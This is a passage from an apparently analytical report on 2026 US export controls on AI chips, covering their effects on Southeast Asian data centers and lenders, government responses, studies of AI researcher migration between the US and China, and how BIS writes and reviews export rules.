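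Small cloud providers can't spread the cost of a compliance department over thousands of customers, as large companies can. Checking a start-up that wants eight chips for a month could cost a small provider more than it earns from the rental. Some providers will presumably turn away customers with complicated ownership, including many that the rule doesn't restrict.

Data-center landlords have a further difficulty, because they may know how much electricity a tenant uses but not who is logging in to the tenant's servers. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, reports that only 16 percent of Southeast Asia's data-center capacity belongs to companies that built it for themselves. The rest is colocation, in which an operator provides the building, power and cooling, and tenants usually bring their own servers.

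### The $12.58 billion tally

SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The AIAIAI.FYI summary includes no method, list of deals, or breakdown of delays and cancellations. The breakdown matters a great deal because delayed deals could still go ahead if BIS grants licenses. SemiAnalysis has better information than most outsiders, but it also has some commercial interest in publishing striking totals.

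*US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) offers a partial check. It cites Bloomberg's finding that four loans totalling $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. The loans were for operators serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, and Bloomberg did not report that any had been cancelled. Lenders were also asking for export-control clauses in their contracts. The totals for stalled loans and stalled cloud contracts are similar, but they should not be added because a loan and a contract may belong to the same project.

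Some of the business at risk belongs to companies from countries not on the list. EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) reports that Nscale, a British cloud provider, has contracts with Tencent, ByteDance and other Chinese companies. Tencent plans to lease capacity in Indonesia on about 6,000 GB300 chips. Each chip has a TPP of 60,000, so the total is about 360 million, or about 30 times the threshold for remote access. Nscale would need permission both to bring the chips into Indonesia and to rent them to Tencent.

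Share and rental prices fell before any of these deals had clearly failed. On November 17, shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company that builds infrastructure for data centers, fell by as much as 19 percent during the day, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). A week later, rental prices for Nvidia's B300 were falling, according to Stan's *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (2026), which quotes the head of Liquid Compute as saying that Asian data centers were "trying to broker it into the US".

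How much more is at risk depends on how many tenants are Chinese, and no public register shows this. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 percent of live capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China through known owners and tenants. In Malaysia and Thailand, the share is above 45 percent. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share across all four countries would be 63 percent.

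Southeast Asian banks share the risk. They made about $15 billion, or 31 percent, of the $48 billion in syndicated data-center loans that Garcia Herrero counts in the region since 2023. Chinese and Southeast Asian banks together had $3.6 billion in projects that get more than 80 percent of their revenue from Chinese customers. Garcia Herrero warns that the $3.6 billion is an underestimate because data are scarce.

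### Two identical orders

Suppose two companies in Johor each order 16 racks of GB300s, or 1,152 chips, to serve Malaysian banks. One is a subsidiary of an American cloud company, and the other belongs to a Malaysian family. They use the same building contractor and guards, and neither plans to take Chinese customers.

| Step | American subsidiary | Malaysian company |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to ship | Seller reports the transaction | Seller applies for a license and waits |
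| Checks on customers | Required | Required |
| Large rentals to Chinese firms | License required | License required |
| Buying used chips from the other company | Seller reports the transaction | License required |

Under a 1995 executive order, the government should resolve a license application within 90 days or refer it to the president, but officials can pause the count while they wait for information. If each chip rented for $3 an hour, a 90-day wait would cost the Malaysian company about $7.5 million in revenue. The company would also keep paying interest on the building, and it couldn't promise customers a starting date.

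The last row of the table may matter more over time. Because the exclusion depends on who receives the chips, the Malaysian company can sell its used chips to its American neighbor without a license, but the neighbor needs one to sell its chips to the Malaysian company. If the Malaysian company runs into trouble, American companies will be its easiest buyers.

The Malaysian company might still get chips without a license if an American company will use them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) notes that the exclusion can apply if either the final recipient or the end user is headquartered in the United States. This arrangement would keep the Malaysian company's data center full, but the company would be renting space to its competitors.

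SemiAnalysis predicted a similar shift under the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025. It expected that rule to hurt many colocation operators in places like Johor without necessarily reducing the total number of chips sold, because large American cloud companies would buy more of them. The November rule works differently but gives the same companies an advantage.

### How the five countries have responded

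Malaysia's first response was cooperative. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators on November 18 to follow the new restrictions. The country has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-center investment since 2021. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, puts the figure for data centers and cloud computing at RM123.5 billion (roughly $30 billion) in the first nine months of 2026.

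Johari also asked Washington to clarify its licensing requirements and how they apply to services for third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) adds that Malaysia's government would notify 117 approved data-center projects once Washington officially communicated the requirements. The rule took effect the next day, so these projects had to comply before the government could tell them what the rule required. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports calls for more guidance and support for companies.

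By December 1, Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). In practice, he can't supply Nvidia chips to any Chinese investors he welcomes. Anwar also said that Malaysia had to consider the role of American companies investing in its semiconductor industry, which suggests a limit to how far the government will push the disagreement.

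Singapore was more guarded. Its ministries said they were "studying the details of this new measure carefully", consulting companies and American officials, and looking for ways to give Singapore businesses trusted access to the technology.

Wen (2026) points out in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* that American and Chinese companies have both pledged billions of dollars to South-east Asia. The rule affects the two groups very differently. The exclusion allows Amazon to go ahead with its plans to invest about $9 billion in Singapore and $5 billion in Thailand, and Microsoft with its plan to invest $1.7 billion in Indonesia. TikTok, which ByteDance controls outside the United States, has pledged $8.8 billion in Thailand and more than 200 billion reais (about $37 billion) for a data center in the Brazilian state of Ceará.

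If ByteDance itself buys restricted chips for Ceará, the headquarters test applies. If a Brazilian company buys them and rents them to TikTok, the exemption for recommender systems might cover the rental, but the Brazilian company would still need a license to receive the chips.

### Small buyers and Chinese subsidiaries

The five-country requirement also applies to buyers who could not plausibly train a frontier model. A university in Kuala Lumpur that wants two servers with eight H100s each appears to need a license, just like a company that wants 10,000 chips.

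Earlier plans made more allowance for small orders. The AI Diffusion Rule had an exception for buyers receiving up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. The November rule probably removed this exception, because Morrison Foerster writes that it removed a number of the earlier rule's exceptions and names only the one for manufacturing as surviving. A draft that the Commerce Department withdrew in early 2026 would have put orders of up to 1,000 GB300 chips in a separate tier, according to Tom's Hardware.

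The university can still rent chips from an American cloud company, perhaps one operating nearby. For a short project, renting may be cheaper than before, because cloud operators that have lost Chinese customers need new ones. But the university would depend on a foreign company's prices and terms, and renting is often a poor choice for a laboratory that uses its chips all day for years.

Nobody has published good figures on how many universities and start-ups have gone without chips because of the controls. American law keeps license applications largely confidential, and a buyer who never applies leaves no record. The effect of the controls is also hard to separate from that of price, since most universities could not afford a large cluster anyway. Researchers at Oxford University counted AI data centers in only 32 countries in 2025. Most other countries lacked them for reasons largely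 unrelated to licensing, such as cost and unreliable electricity, although a license requirement makes it harder to catch up.

Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies face stricter limits than these buyers. A Chinese carmaker's factory in Thailand that wants eight H100s to inspect paintwork needs a license, and BIS presumes denial, even if neither the factory nor its parent does any military work. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the May 2026 guidance on such subsidiaries did not cut off servicing or require data centers to stop using chips they already had. The factory could also rent chips, since eight H100s are far below the level at which the provider would need a license. The burden is therefore heaviest on subsidiaries that need a lot of computing power or can't send their data to someone else's servers.

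### Is the risk really higher in these five countries?

The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the new list by saying the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Elsewhere in the rule it makes the stronger claim that the risk is "unacceptable". Its summary of the rule gives no figures for any of the five.

The public evidence is strongest for Malaysia, and includes Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese and Malaysian trade records. Nanos and colleagues point to a different mismatch, in which China reports 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports shipping to China. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sends them, so the gap would include Taiwanese servers that reached China through Malaysia or any other country. Nanos and colleagues also calculate that servers in the trade data for Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average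 of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which they consider too much for ordinary servers. Dubitsky's *Nvidia* (2026), which is very critical of the company, relays Bloomberg's analysis of customs records that show about 136,000 Nvidia chips going to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. The records don't establish that the chips later left Malaysia.

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export or transship American AI chips. Alhadjri and Zain (2026) report in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* that customs and other agencies will help review past shipments. Singapore has been a route for suspect shipments, and in February 2025 it charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million that had gone on to Malaysia.

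The server prices are some evidence of diversion in Indonesia. In the best-known Indonesian case, however, the chips did not have to leave the building, because INF Tech, a Chinese company, rented 2,300 Blackwell chips there, according to Introl, a data-center contractor. Thailand's high share of Chinese-linked capacity is also weak evidence of diversion, since Chinese companies could be using chips that stay in Thailand. None of these figures concern Brazil.

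BIS left Japan off the list, though Japan would be an obvious candidate if the test were Chinese demand for rented chips. Introl reports that Tencent secured 15,000 Blackwell chips there through a Japanese provider, in contracts worth $1.2 billion. The omission makes sense if BIS considered only the risk that chips disappear, since it has a separate control for rentals.

BIS may have intelligence it can't publish, and Malaysia would probably be on any list based on public evidence. The case for treating American ownership as a safeguard is weaker. Nanos and colleagues believe the United States is the largest source of chips reexported to China.

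## What do the restrictions do to researchers' work and careers?

About half of the world's leading AI researchers began their careers in China. Most of them now work there, whereas in 2019 most were in the United States. American visa rules and investigations probably explain some of the change, but Chinese universities and companies have also become much better places to do AI research since 2019.

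### Where leading AI researchers train and work

Most talent counts are based on researchers with papers at NeurIPS, one of the field's most selective conferences, and use the country of a person's first degree as a rough guide to nationality. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), from MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, covers the 2019 and 2022 conferences. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) adds details from the 2019 sample of 675 people. For 2025, City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports a count by *The Economist*.

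| Measure | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who started out in China | 29% | 47% | 50% |
| Researchers working in China | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Researchers working in the United States | 59% | 42% | Not reported |
| China-trained researchers who were in China | 37% | Not reported | Nearly 70% |

Despite these figures, the number of Chinese researchers working abroad has probably grown. China-trained people outside China fell from about 18 percent of the whole group in 2019 (63 percent of 29 percent) to about 15 percent in 2025, but the number of accepted papers rose from 1,428 to 5,290 over the same period, according to MacroPolo and KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. The bigger change is that China now has far more leading researchers who stayed at home.

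Counts of papers by institution show a similar shift. The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) reports that the US had about 32 percent of papers at a leading AI conference, while mainland China and Hong Kong together had more than half.

American AI still depends heavily on people from abroad. KrASIA cites the Paulson Institute's finding that 38 percent of top AI researchers at American organizations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. Non-citizens earn nearly half of AI-related doctorates in the United States, according to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025).

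India is the other large source of researchers. People with Indian first degrees made up 11 percent of the researchers at American institutions in 2019. MacroPolo found that nearly all leading Indian researchers went abroad in 2019, but that by 2022 a fifth of them worked in India.

Newer data suggest the United States is attracting fewer people from other countries too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports a US net inflow of 26.0 AI authors and inventors in 2025, down from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 (both are 12-month rolling averages). India had the largest net outflow, at 16.9. The data supplier identifies talent only outside China, so the figures are poor evidence about Chinese researchers.

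They are also poor evidence against the $100,000 H-1B fee, which began only in September 2025. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell 80 percent in the last year alone. If that figure comes from the same data series, the inflow had already dropped to about 130 in 2024, before President Trump returned to office.

### Who stayed in the United States and who went to DeepSeek

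Sheehan and Zhuang mainly asked whether Chinese researchers already in the United States were leaving. Exactly 100 people in the 2019 sample had come from China and worked or studied at American institutions. By late 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Of those 87 people, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts.

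The sample is small, so the true share who stayed could easily be several points higher or lower. Even so, the share is close to the earlier rate. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that through 2018 nine in ten Chinese citizens who earned AI doctorates in the United States stayed for at least five years. Six years of visa threats, investigations and the pandemic seem to have driven out few of the people who were already established.

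A few departures can still matter a great deal. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and then founded Moonshot, now one of China's leading AI developers. Sheehan and Zhuang caution that people go home for varied and often personal reasons.

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) found that only 24 percent of the researchers named on DeepSeek's first five papers had any ties to the United States, and 63 percent of those had spent just one year there. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update covering 356 researchers named on seven papers. Johnston and Zegart could trace the affiliations of 271, and 145 of these, or 53.5 percent, had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. The 80 with any American affiliation were the most cited, averaging 4,108 citations each.

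Johnston and Zegart conclude that the United States has trouble keeping the researchers it trains, partly because 70.3 percent of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. Their data can't establish this because they began with people who had written papers for a company in Hangzhou, so someone who left Beijing for Stanford and then joined Google would never appear in their sample. Sheehan and Zhuang began with people in the United States, so their one-in-ten figure is a much better guide to how many leave. Johnston and Zegart also report that the length of a researcher's stay in America did not predict whether they went home, but only 13 authors had stayed for five years or more.

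The DeepSeek study is stronger evidence for its other conclusion, that China can now staff a frontier laboratory largely with people who have never worked or studied abroad. An American visa rule can't keep knowledge from those people, because they weren't going to come to the United States anyway.

### What fear does to research

The most careful studies of how researchers react to official suspicion are mostly about sciences other than AI. Many examine the China Initiative, a Justice Department program that ran from 2018 to 2022. Its stated purpose was to stop economic espionage, but many of its cases against academics were about failures to disclose Chinese ties on grant applications. In January 2021, for example, agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT. Prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later, but by then the university had closed his laboratory and his research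 group had dispersed.

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities. They ran the survey between December 2021 and March 2022 for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group that formed in response to Chen's arrest. Among the results:

- 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers.
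- 65 percent worried about collaborating with China.
- 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States.
- 45 percent of those who had held federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more.

Most of the people avoiding grants said they feared legal liability for a mistake on a form. The fear is plausible after a run of prosecutions over disclosure, and it can lead scientists to give up funding that no official has refused them.

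Xie and colleagues warn that their sample was not random and that its biases probably exaggerate the harm. Scientists angry about the China Initiative had more reason to respond. It is also much easier to consider leaving than to leave, and they note that only a very small share of the whole group had returned to China. At the same time, 89 percent of respondents said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

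This study is also the closest to AI, because it included computer scientists. Faculty in engineering and computer science were much more likely than others to consider avoiding federal grants. The difference disappeared once Xie and colleagues accounted for how fearful people were, which suggests that fear was the reason.

### What happened to the papers

In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (2024), Jia, Roberts and colleagues studied scientists' publications rather than their statements. In August 2018 the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, asked universities to look into undisclosed foreign funding. The resulting investigations involved at least 214 scientists, and about 90 percent of the cases concerned China.

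Jia and colleagues compared 35,140 American life scientists who had written papers with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 to 78,086 who had worked with foreigners from other countries but not with anyone in China. Comparing the change in each group removes anything that affected both equally. For instance, citations fell for everyone because newer papers have had less time to collect them. Citations fell about 10 percent more for the scientists with collaborators in China, and the number of papers fell only about 2 percent more.

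Jia and colleagues can't tell whether citations dropped because the work got worse or because other scientists avoided citing it. Interviews with 12 scientists give some support to the first explanation. Several had lost access to laboratories, equipment or graduate students in China, and two thought their best work had come from the collaborations they were now giving up. Others said they often consulted university administrators about rules that kept changing.

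Probably few of the scientists in the study were under investigation themselves, yet the decline appeared at most universities, including those with no publicly reported case. *Pandora's Box* reports that the agency's director, Monica Bertagnolli, has since acknowledged that government actions unintentionally created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers.

In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) covered all of science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They used résumés that academics posted online, including those of 129,223 people who started doctorates between 2008 and 2019, and inferred from names whether people were ethnically Chinese. After 2016, when relations between the United States and China began to worsen, ethnically Chinese students became 15 percent less likely to enter American doctoral programs than one would expect from the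 comparison group. Those who did come became 4 percent less likely to stay in the United States after graduating.

Using publication records, Flynn and colleagues also found that the output of ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States fell by 8 to 11 percent. Researchers in China who had relied on American science saw little or no decline, although they cited recent American work less. These results suggest that American pressure, if it was meant to slow Chinese science, mostly slowed science in America. In a policy brief, Simon (2026) similarly warns that restrictions could weaken the American talent system more than they harm China.

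### Does the same apply to AI?

AI researchers may react differently from biologists. Many work for companies and don't need federal grants, so fear of disclosure forms affects them less. Flynn and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sim and Hong, which found that highly skilled Chinese immigrants in American companies put more effort into their jobs as tensions rose. Perhaps they felt they had to prove themselves, or couldn't risk losing a job their visa depended on.

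Collaboration in AI also seems to have survived better than one might expect. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports findings that researchers in the US and China continue to work together despite hostile language from both governments. Publishing helps because researchers can build on each other's posted papers and code without a contract or a shared grant.

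Still, official pressure has disrupted professional life in computing. In May 2019, soon after BIS put Huawei on the Entity List, lawyers' caution led the engineering association IEEE to bar the company's employees from reviewing papers for its journals. IEEE lifted the ban within days, after the Commerce Department clarified that the rules did not require it.

Several Chinese AI engineers and researchers in the United States also told Sheehan and Zhuang that customs officers had confiscated and searched electronic devices belonging to them or to people they knew. This gives researchers who carry unpublished models on their laptops a reason to travel less.

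### Jobs that move when the worker can't

Limits on work visas affect Indian researchers more than Chinese ones, because Indians receive most H-1Bs. *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon, 2020) studies how American multinationals respond when they can't get these visas. A sharp cut to the annual cap in 2004 hurt companies that relied on H-1B workers much more than companies that didn't. The dependent companies then increased employment at their foreign affiliates by 27 percent more than the others, according to NBER's *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020).

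Glennon estimates that a company hires 0.4 people abroad for each visa it fails to get, or 0.9 if it is among the most international. At the higher rate, a company like Google would hire about 900 more people abroad if the government refused it 1,000 visas. A startup with a single office in San Francisco has no foreign office where it could place its preferred candidate, who may work for someone else instead.

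The study covers multinationals in general, and the 2004 cap worked differently from a $100,000 fee. But AI work should be at least as easy to move as most skilled work, since an engineer in Bangalore can use chips in Virginia over a network. The job that moves may not go to the person who lost the visa. That person might end up with a good position at home, a lower salary or a career outside AI, and Glennon's figures don't show which.

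### Delay, refusal and the decision to leave early

A refused visa is the clearest way a restriction can change a career, but a delay can do much the same damage. Sheehan and Zhuang describe how long waits for renewals left Chinese students unsure whether they could finish their degrees. A student who needs a new visa to return from a trip home may decide not to visit her parents for five years. That worry is reasonable, since the doctoral student in AI for transportation did go home and was then refused a visa under Proclamation 10043.

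People who expect trouble may also decide not to apply, and refusal figures don't include them. Flynn and colleagues think this self-selection explains much of what they found. Many of the missing students went to other English-speaking countries, so they had not lost interest in studying abroad.

Since 2026 Chinese researchers have also had to consider Beijing's travel approvals, which may make it harder to leave as they become more successful in China. A 22-year-old who has just graduated in computer science from Tsinghua University can probably still leave for a doctorate in Toronto without special permission, because agencies reportedly decide who needs approval by how important they are. If she stays, joins DeepSeek and leads the development of one of its models at 32, she may need approval for a holiday in Thailand, and so may her husband and children.

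That gives an ambitious graduate a reason to leave China early. It also gives someone already in California a reason to turn down a job in Beijing, since she might not be free to leave if she changed her mind. The Chinese government may therefore keep more of its senior researchers but attract fewer back, even though it has spent heavily on bringing scientists home.

American rules make it harder to leave China early in a career. If the graduate had studied at Beihang instead, the 2020 proclamation would probably keep her out of an American doctoral program, and Toronto or Singapore would be more realistic. If she waits until she has a strong record, American employers will want her more, but Chinese officials may by then want her to stay. None of this can appear in counts that end in 2025, because the approvals only came to light in May 2026. This reasoning is a guess about incentives, and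 many people will stay for reasons unrelated to either government, such as family, language or a better job.

### Can one rule explain the changes?

*Reverse Brain Drain?*, the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' summary of the published version of Xie and colleagues' study, reports that departures of Chinese-descent scientists from the United States rose by 75 percent after the China Initiative began. Departures grew from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021. Not all of this rise can be credited to the Initiative, because return migration to China had already been growing for years. By 2018, the number of junior scientists returning each year in engineering and computer science, as in the other fields, was already four to five times its 2005–2010 level. By 2021 it was five to six times that level, so most of the growth came before the Initiative could have had much effect.

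The pandemic makes the later years especially hard to interpret. Both countries restricted travel in 2020, and in late 2025 daily flights between them were still below 30 percent of the pre-pandemic number. A Chinese scientist who left Boston in 2021 may have feared prosecution or wanted to be near elderly parents she had not seen for two years. Jia and colleagues can partly separate the pandemic's effects in their own study, because the scientists with Chinese collaborators had been more productive and their lead began to shrink in 2019, before the pandemic. They also found larger declines in fields that relied more on NIH money, which the pandemic alone would not explain. But they can't fully separate the effects of the NIH investigations from those of the China Initiative, which began the same year as the investigations.

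Better opportunities in China are probably the most important rival explanation for why more AI graduates stay there. Ten years ago, China had few places to work on the most advanced models. Now a researcher can join DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba and work in her own language. Business Report's *Is America losing its edge in the global talent race?* also cites Chinese salaries and relocation packages, and American cuts to research funding. More graduates would have stayed in China over the past decade even if Washington had changed nothing.

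Flynn and colleagues have the best reply to this. Opportunities in China can't easily explain why students switched from the United States to other English-speaking countries, or why Chinese applications and enrollments fell more at universities in Republican-leaning states. Proclamation 10043 and the pandemic can't explain the result either, because the data on new doctoral students end in 2019. Flynn and colleagues point out that the effects began around 2016, before most of the concrete measures, and that earlier research found no rise in student-visa refusals for Chinese applicants in this period. They therefore blame a general sense of hostility more than any particular rule. If they are right, repealing one rule might not bring many students back.

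The deemed export rule is unlikely to have caused large changes in AI, since most AI research needs no license under it. The 2020 proclamation is more likely to have done so. Researchers could test this by comparing Beihang's graduates with those of a similar university that the proclamation probably doesn't cover, since both groups faced the same pandemic and the same job market in China. If far more of Beihang's graduates stopped going to American doctoral programs after May 2020, the proclamation would be the most likely reason. But the list of covered institutions is unpublished, so students at the other university may also have stayed away in case their own was on it, which would make the proclamation's effect look smaller than it was.

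The $100,000 fee allows a similar comparison because it generally did not apply to graduates already on student visas. If hiring from abroad fell relative to hiring on campus, that would suggest the fee had acted as a barrier. But when a company hired a graduate on campus instead of an engineer from Bangalore, hiring from abroad would fall by one and campus hiring would rise by one, so the comparison would overstate how many AI jobs were lost because of the fee.

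## Who writes the rules, and how can they be challenged?

A federal judge in California blocked the $100,000 visa fee in September 2026 because agencies had not let the public comment first. A company could not use that argument to overturn a chip rule. BIS acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and Congress exempted nearly everything officials do under that Act from the ordinary law on how agencies make rules and how courts review them.

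### What the 2018 Act allows

The Act gives the president the power to control exports. The Commerce Secretary uses this power on the president's behalf, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments and other agencies as appropriate. Consultation does not give any other department a legal veto over a rule. In practice, other departments usually see drafts, and serious disagreements go to the White House.

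A single sentence in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* section on export controls exempts these functions from the main parts of the Administrative Procedure Act. That law normally requires an agency to publish a draft rule, take comments and answer the important ones, and it lets anyone harmed by the final rule ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary. BIS doesn't have to publish a draft or answer comments, and its opponents can't bring that kind of suit.

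The main exception is for penalties. BIS must offer a hearing before it fines someone, so a company has more procedural rights in a penalty case than in rulemaking.

Congress directed officials to use export controls only after considering the effect on the American economy, and only as far as national security or foreign policy requires. But because ordinary court review isn't available, an outsider has almost no way to enforce this standard. Congress also requires the president to notify one committee in each chamber before changing the EAR and to explain the change, but the committees can't block it.

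The exemption is older than the 2018 Act. ACUS, a federal body that studies how agencies work, described the same arrangement under the previous export statute, which made licensing decisions "final and unreviewable". Defenders argue that judges are badly placed to second-guess decisions about foreign threats. But even without the exemption, BIS could probably still issue many chip rules without notice, because the Administrative Procedure Act already lets agencies skip notice and comment for military and foreign affairs. It would have to defend those rules in court, though.

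### How the November 2026 rule came about

The rule followed an unusually open quarrel over Megaspeed. *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that at a White House meeting two days after the midterm elections, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick why the company was not on the Entity List. Lutnick reportedly said he would look into it. The Commerce Department denies that the conversation took place.

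Bessent criticized the Commerce Department on CNBC on November 13, saying that Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had for months favored listing Megaspeed, but that Commerce "has the pen" (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*).

Three days later, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the remote-access rule and announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. Agencies rarely say that someone else wrote their rules. After that week's argument, the announcement looks more like Commerce distancing itself from the rule, though BIS may have meant to share the credit.

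The council's involvement was less new than Treasury's. In the last weeks of the Biden administration, trade associations complained that the council and BIS were planning a rule without proper consultation, according to NFTC's *Leading industry associations call on administration to cease publication*.

BIS put the text on public display on November 16, and it became law on publication three days later. Comments are due by January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster. That leaves BIS four weeks to read them and make changes before the February 17 deadline for data centers with large Chinese customers.

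An interim final rule lets the public comment but doesn't guarantee that the agency will respond. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does sometimes act on public requests, and it issued the January 2025 due diligence rule partly because members of the public had asked for more procedures. But a year later it issued its new policy on chip sales to China directly as a final rule. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year in Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a decline in BIS's public engagement over this period.

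### The advisory committees

BIS can also consult industry through its technical advisory committees before it publishes anything. The committee for chips and computers has had up to 60 members, according to BIS's *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee Charter* (2025). The Commerce Secretary appoints them and can dismiss them at will. They are unpaid and must be able to qualify for a Secret security clearance. The charter budgets for less than a third of one employee's time to support the committee.

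Industry members come from companies that make controlled or potentially controlled products. They must be US citizens and keep internal deliberations confidential, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)* page. A Chinese-born chip designer with a green card can't serve, although the EAR treat her as a US person.

The system has shrunk to two committees on the page, one for emerging technology and a new one for deregulation. The committee for chips and computers is no longer listed, and neither are any upcoming meetings. The new committee's page, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deregulation and Simplification Technical Advisory Committee (DASTAC)*, shows "Coming soon" in place of the members' names. BIS canceled all seven committee meetings scheduled from mid-October to December 2025. A government shutdown accounts for most of the cancellations,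 but not the one in December.

Most of the committees' work is closed to the public. For the emerging-technology committee's meeting on June 2, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) scheduled 15 minutes of open session and six and a half hours of closed session. Its legal grounds for closing the meeting were protecting trade secrets and avoiding disclosures that could frustrate a planned action. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Limiting Public Access to Advisory Committees, Sparking Industry Concerns* (2025) reports that BIS had begun restricting even the public sessions, which companies had used to give feedback on new rules.

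### Does advance notice lead to stockpiling?

The best argument for secrecy is that buyers who know a control is coming will stock up. The clearest example is high-bandwidth memory. By the summer of 2024 the press had reported that the US government planned to restrict it, and in August Reuters reported that Chinese companies, including Huawei, were stockpiling it from Samsung. The government imposed the control in December, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei was still using stockpiled or smuggled memory in 2026.

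Sales of chipmaking machines show a similar pattern. The Dutch government published its licensing rule in June 2023, and it took effect in September. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third. ASML said it was mostly filling old orders, which is plausible because the machines take a long time to build, but Chinese customers also had strong reason to want them quickly.

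The chip rule of October 2023 suggests how the government could give notice of new controls without starting a rush to export. The rule was due to take effect on November 16, about a month after its release, with comments open until December, according to the National Law Review. Within a week of the release, the government told Nvidia that the license requirement already applied to its main data-center chips. Because Nvidia and AMD sell most of the relevant chips, letters to those two companies could prevent most of a rush while giving everyone else time to prepare.

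The AI Diffusion Rule is a less useful test. The deadline for comments and for complying with most of the rule was May 15, 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. BIS abandoned the rule two days earlier. Any rush of orders in the months before the deadline could also have come from tariffs or growing demand for AI. The delay gave opponents time to campaign against the rule before it disrupted anyone's business.

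BIS doesn't always keep its plans secret. Officials discussed the affiliates rule in public before issuing it, according to Mondaq's *New BIS 50% rule will significantly impact US businesses exporting advanced technology*. By late August 2026, The Information had reported on the remote-access rule in *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*. Such partial secrecy can leave small companies uninformed while those with good lawyers and contacts prepare.

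The stockpiling argument is strong for the November rule's license requirement for Malaysia but weak for its control on rentals. If BIS had announced the license requirement two months early, dealers could have rushed chips to Malaysia and perhaps on to China. But nobody can stockpile rented computing time. A provider who hurried chips into a data center would still need a license to start large rentals to Chinese firms after the rule took effect, and BIS gave existing providers 90 days anyway. BIS could have published the rental control as a draft without much harm.

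### Applying for a license

If a distributor applies to send 1,152 chips to the Malaysian company in Johor, BIS refers the application to the Defense, State and Energy departments, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. A department that doesn't reply in time counts as having no objection. Treasury wrote the rule that created the requirement, but it has no regular role in reviewing applications.

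If the departments disagree, the case goes to an Operating Committee and then, if necessary, to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, as CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* explains. The distributor is not present at any stage. Commerce appoints the Operating Committee's chair, who generally decides after hearing from the other departments. For a few subjects, including "emerging or foundational technology", the committee may decide by majority vote instead. The Advisory Committee also decides by majority. A department that still objects can take the case to a cabinet-level board and finally to the president.

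Before BIS denies a license, it must notify the applicant and allow 20 days for a response. After a denial, the applicant has 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary who runs BIS, and the Under Secretary's decision is final. A different official may have made the original decision, but the appeal stays within the same agency.

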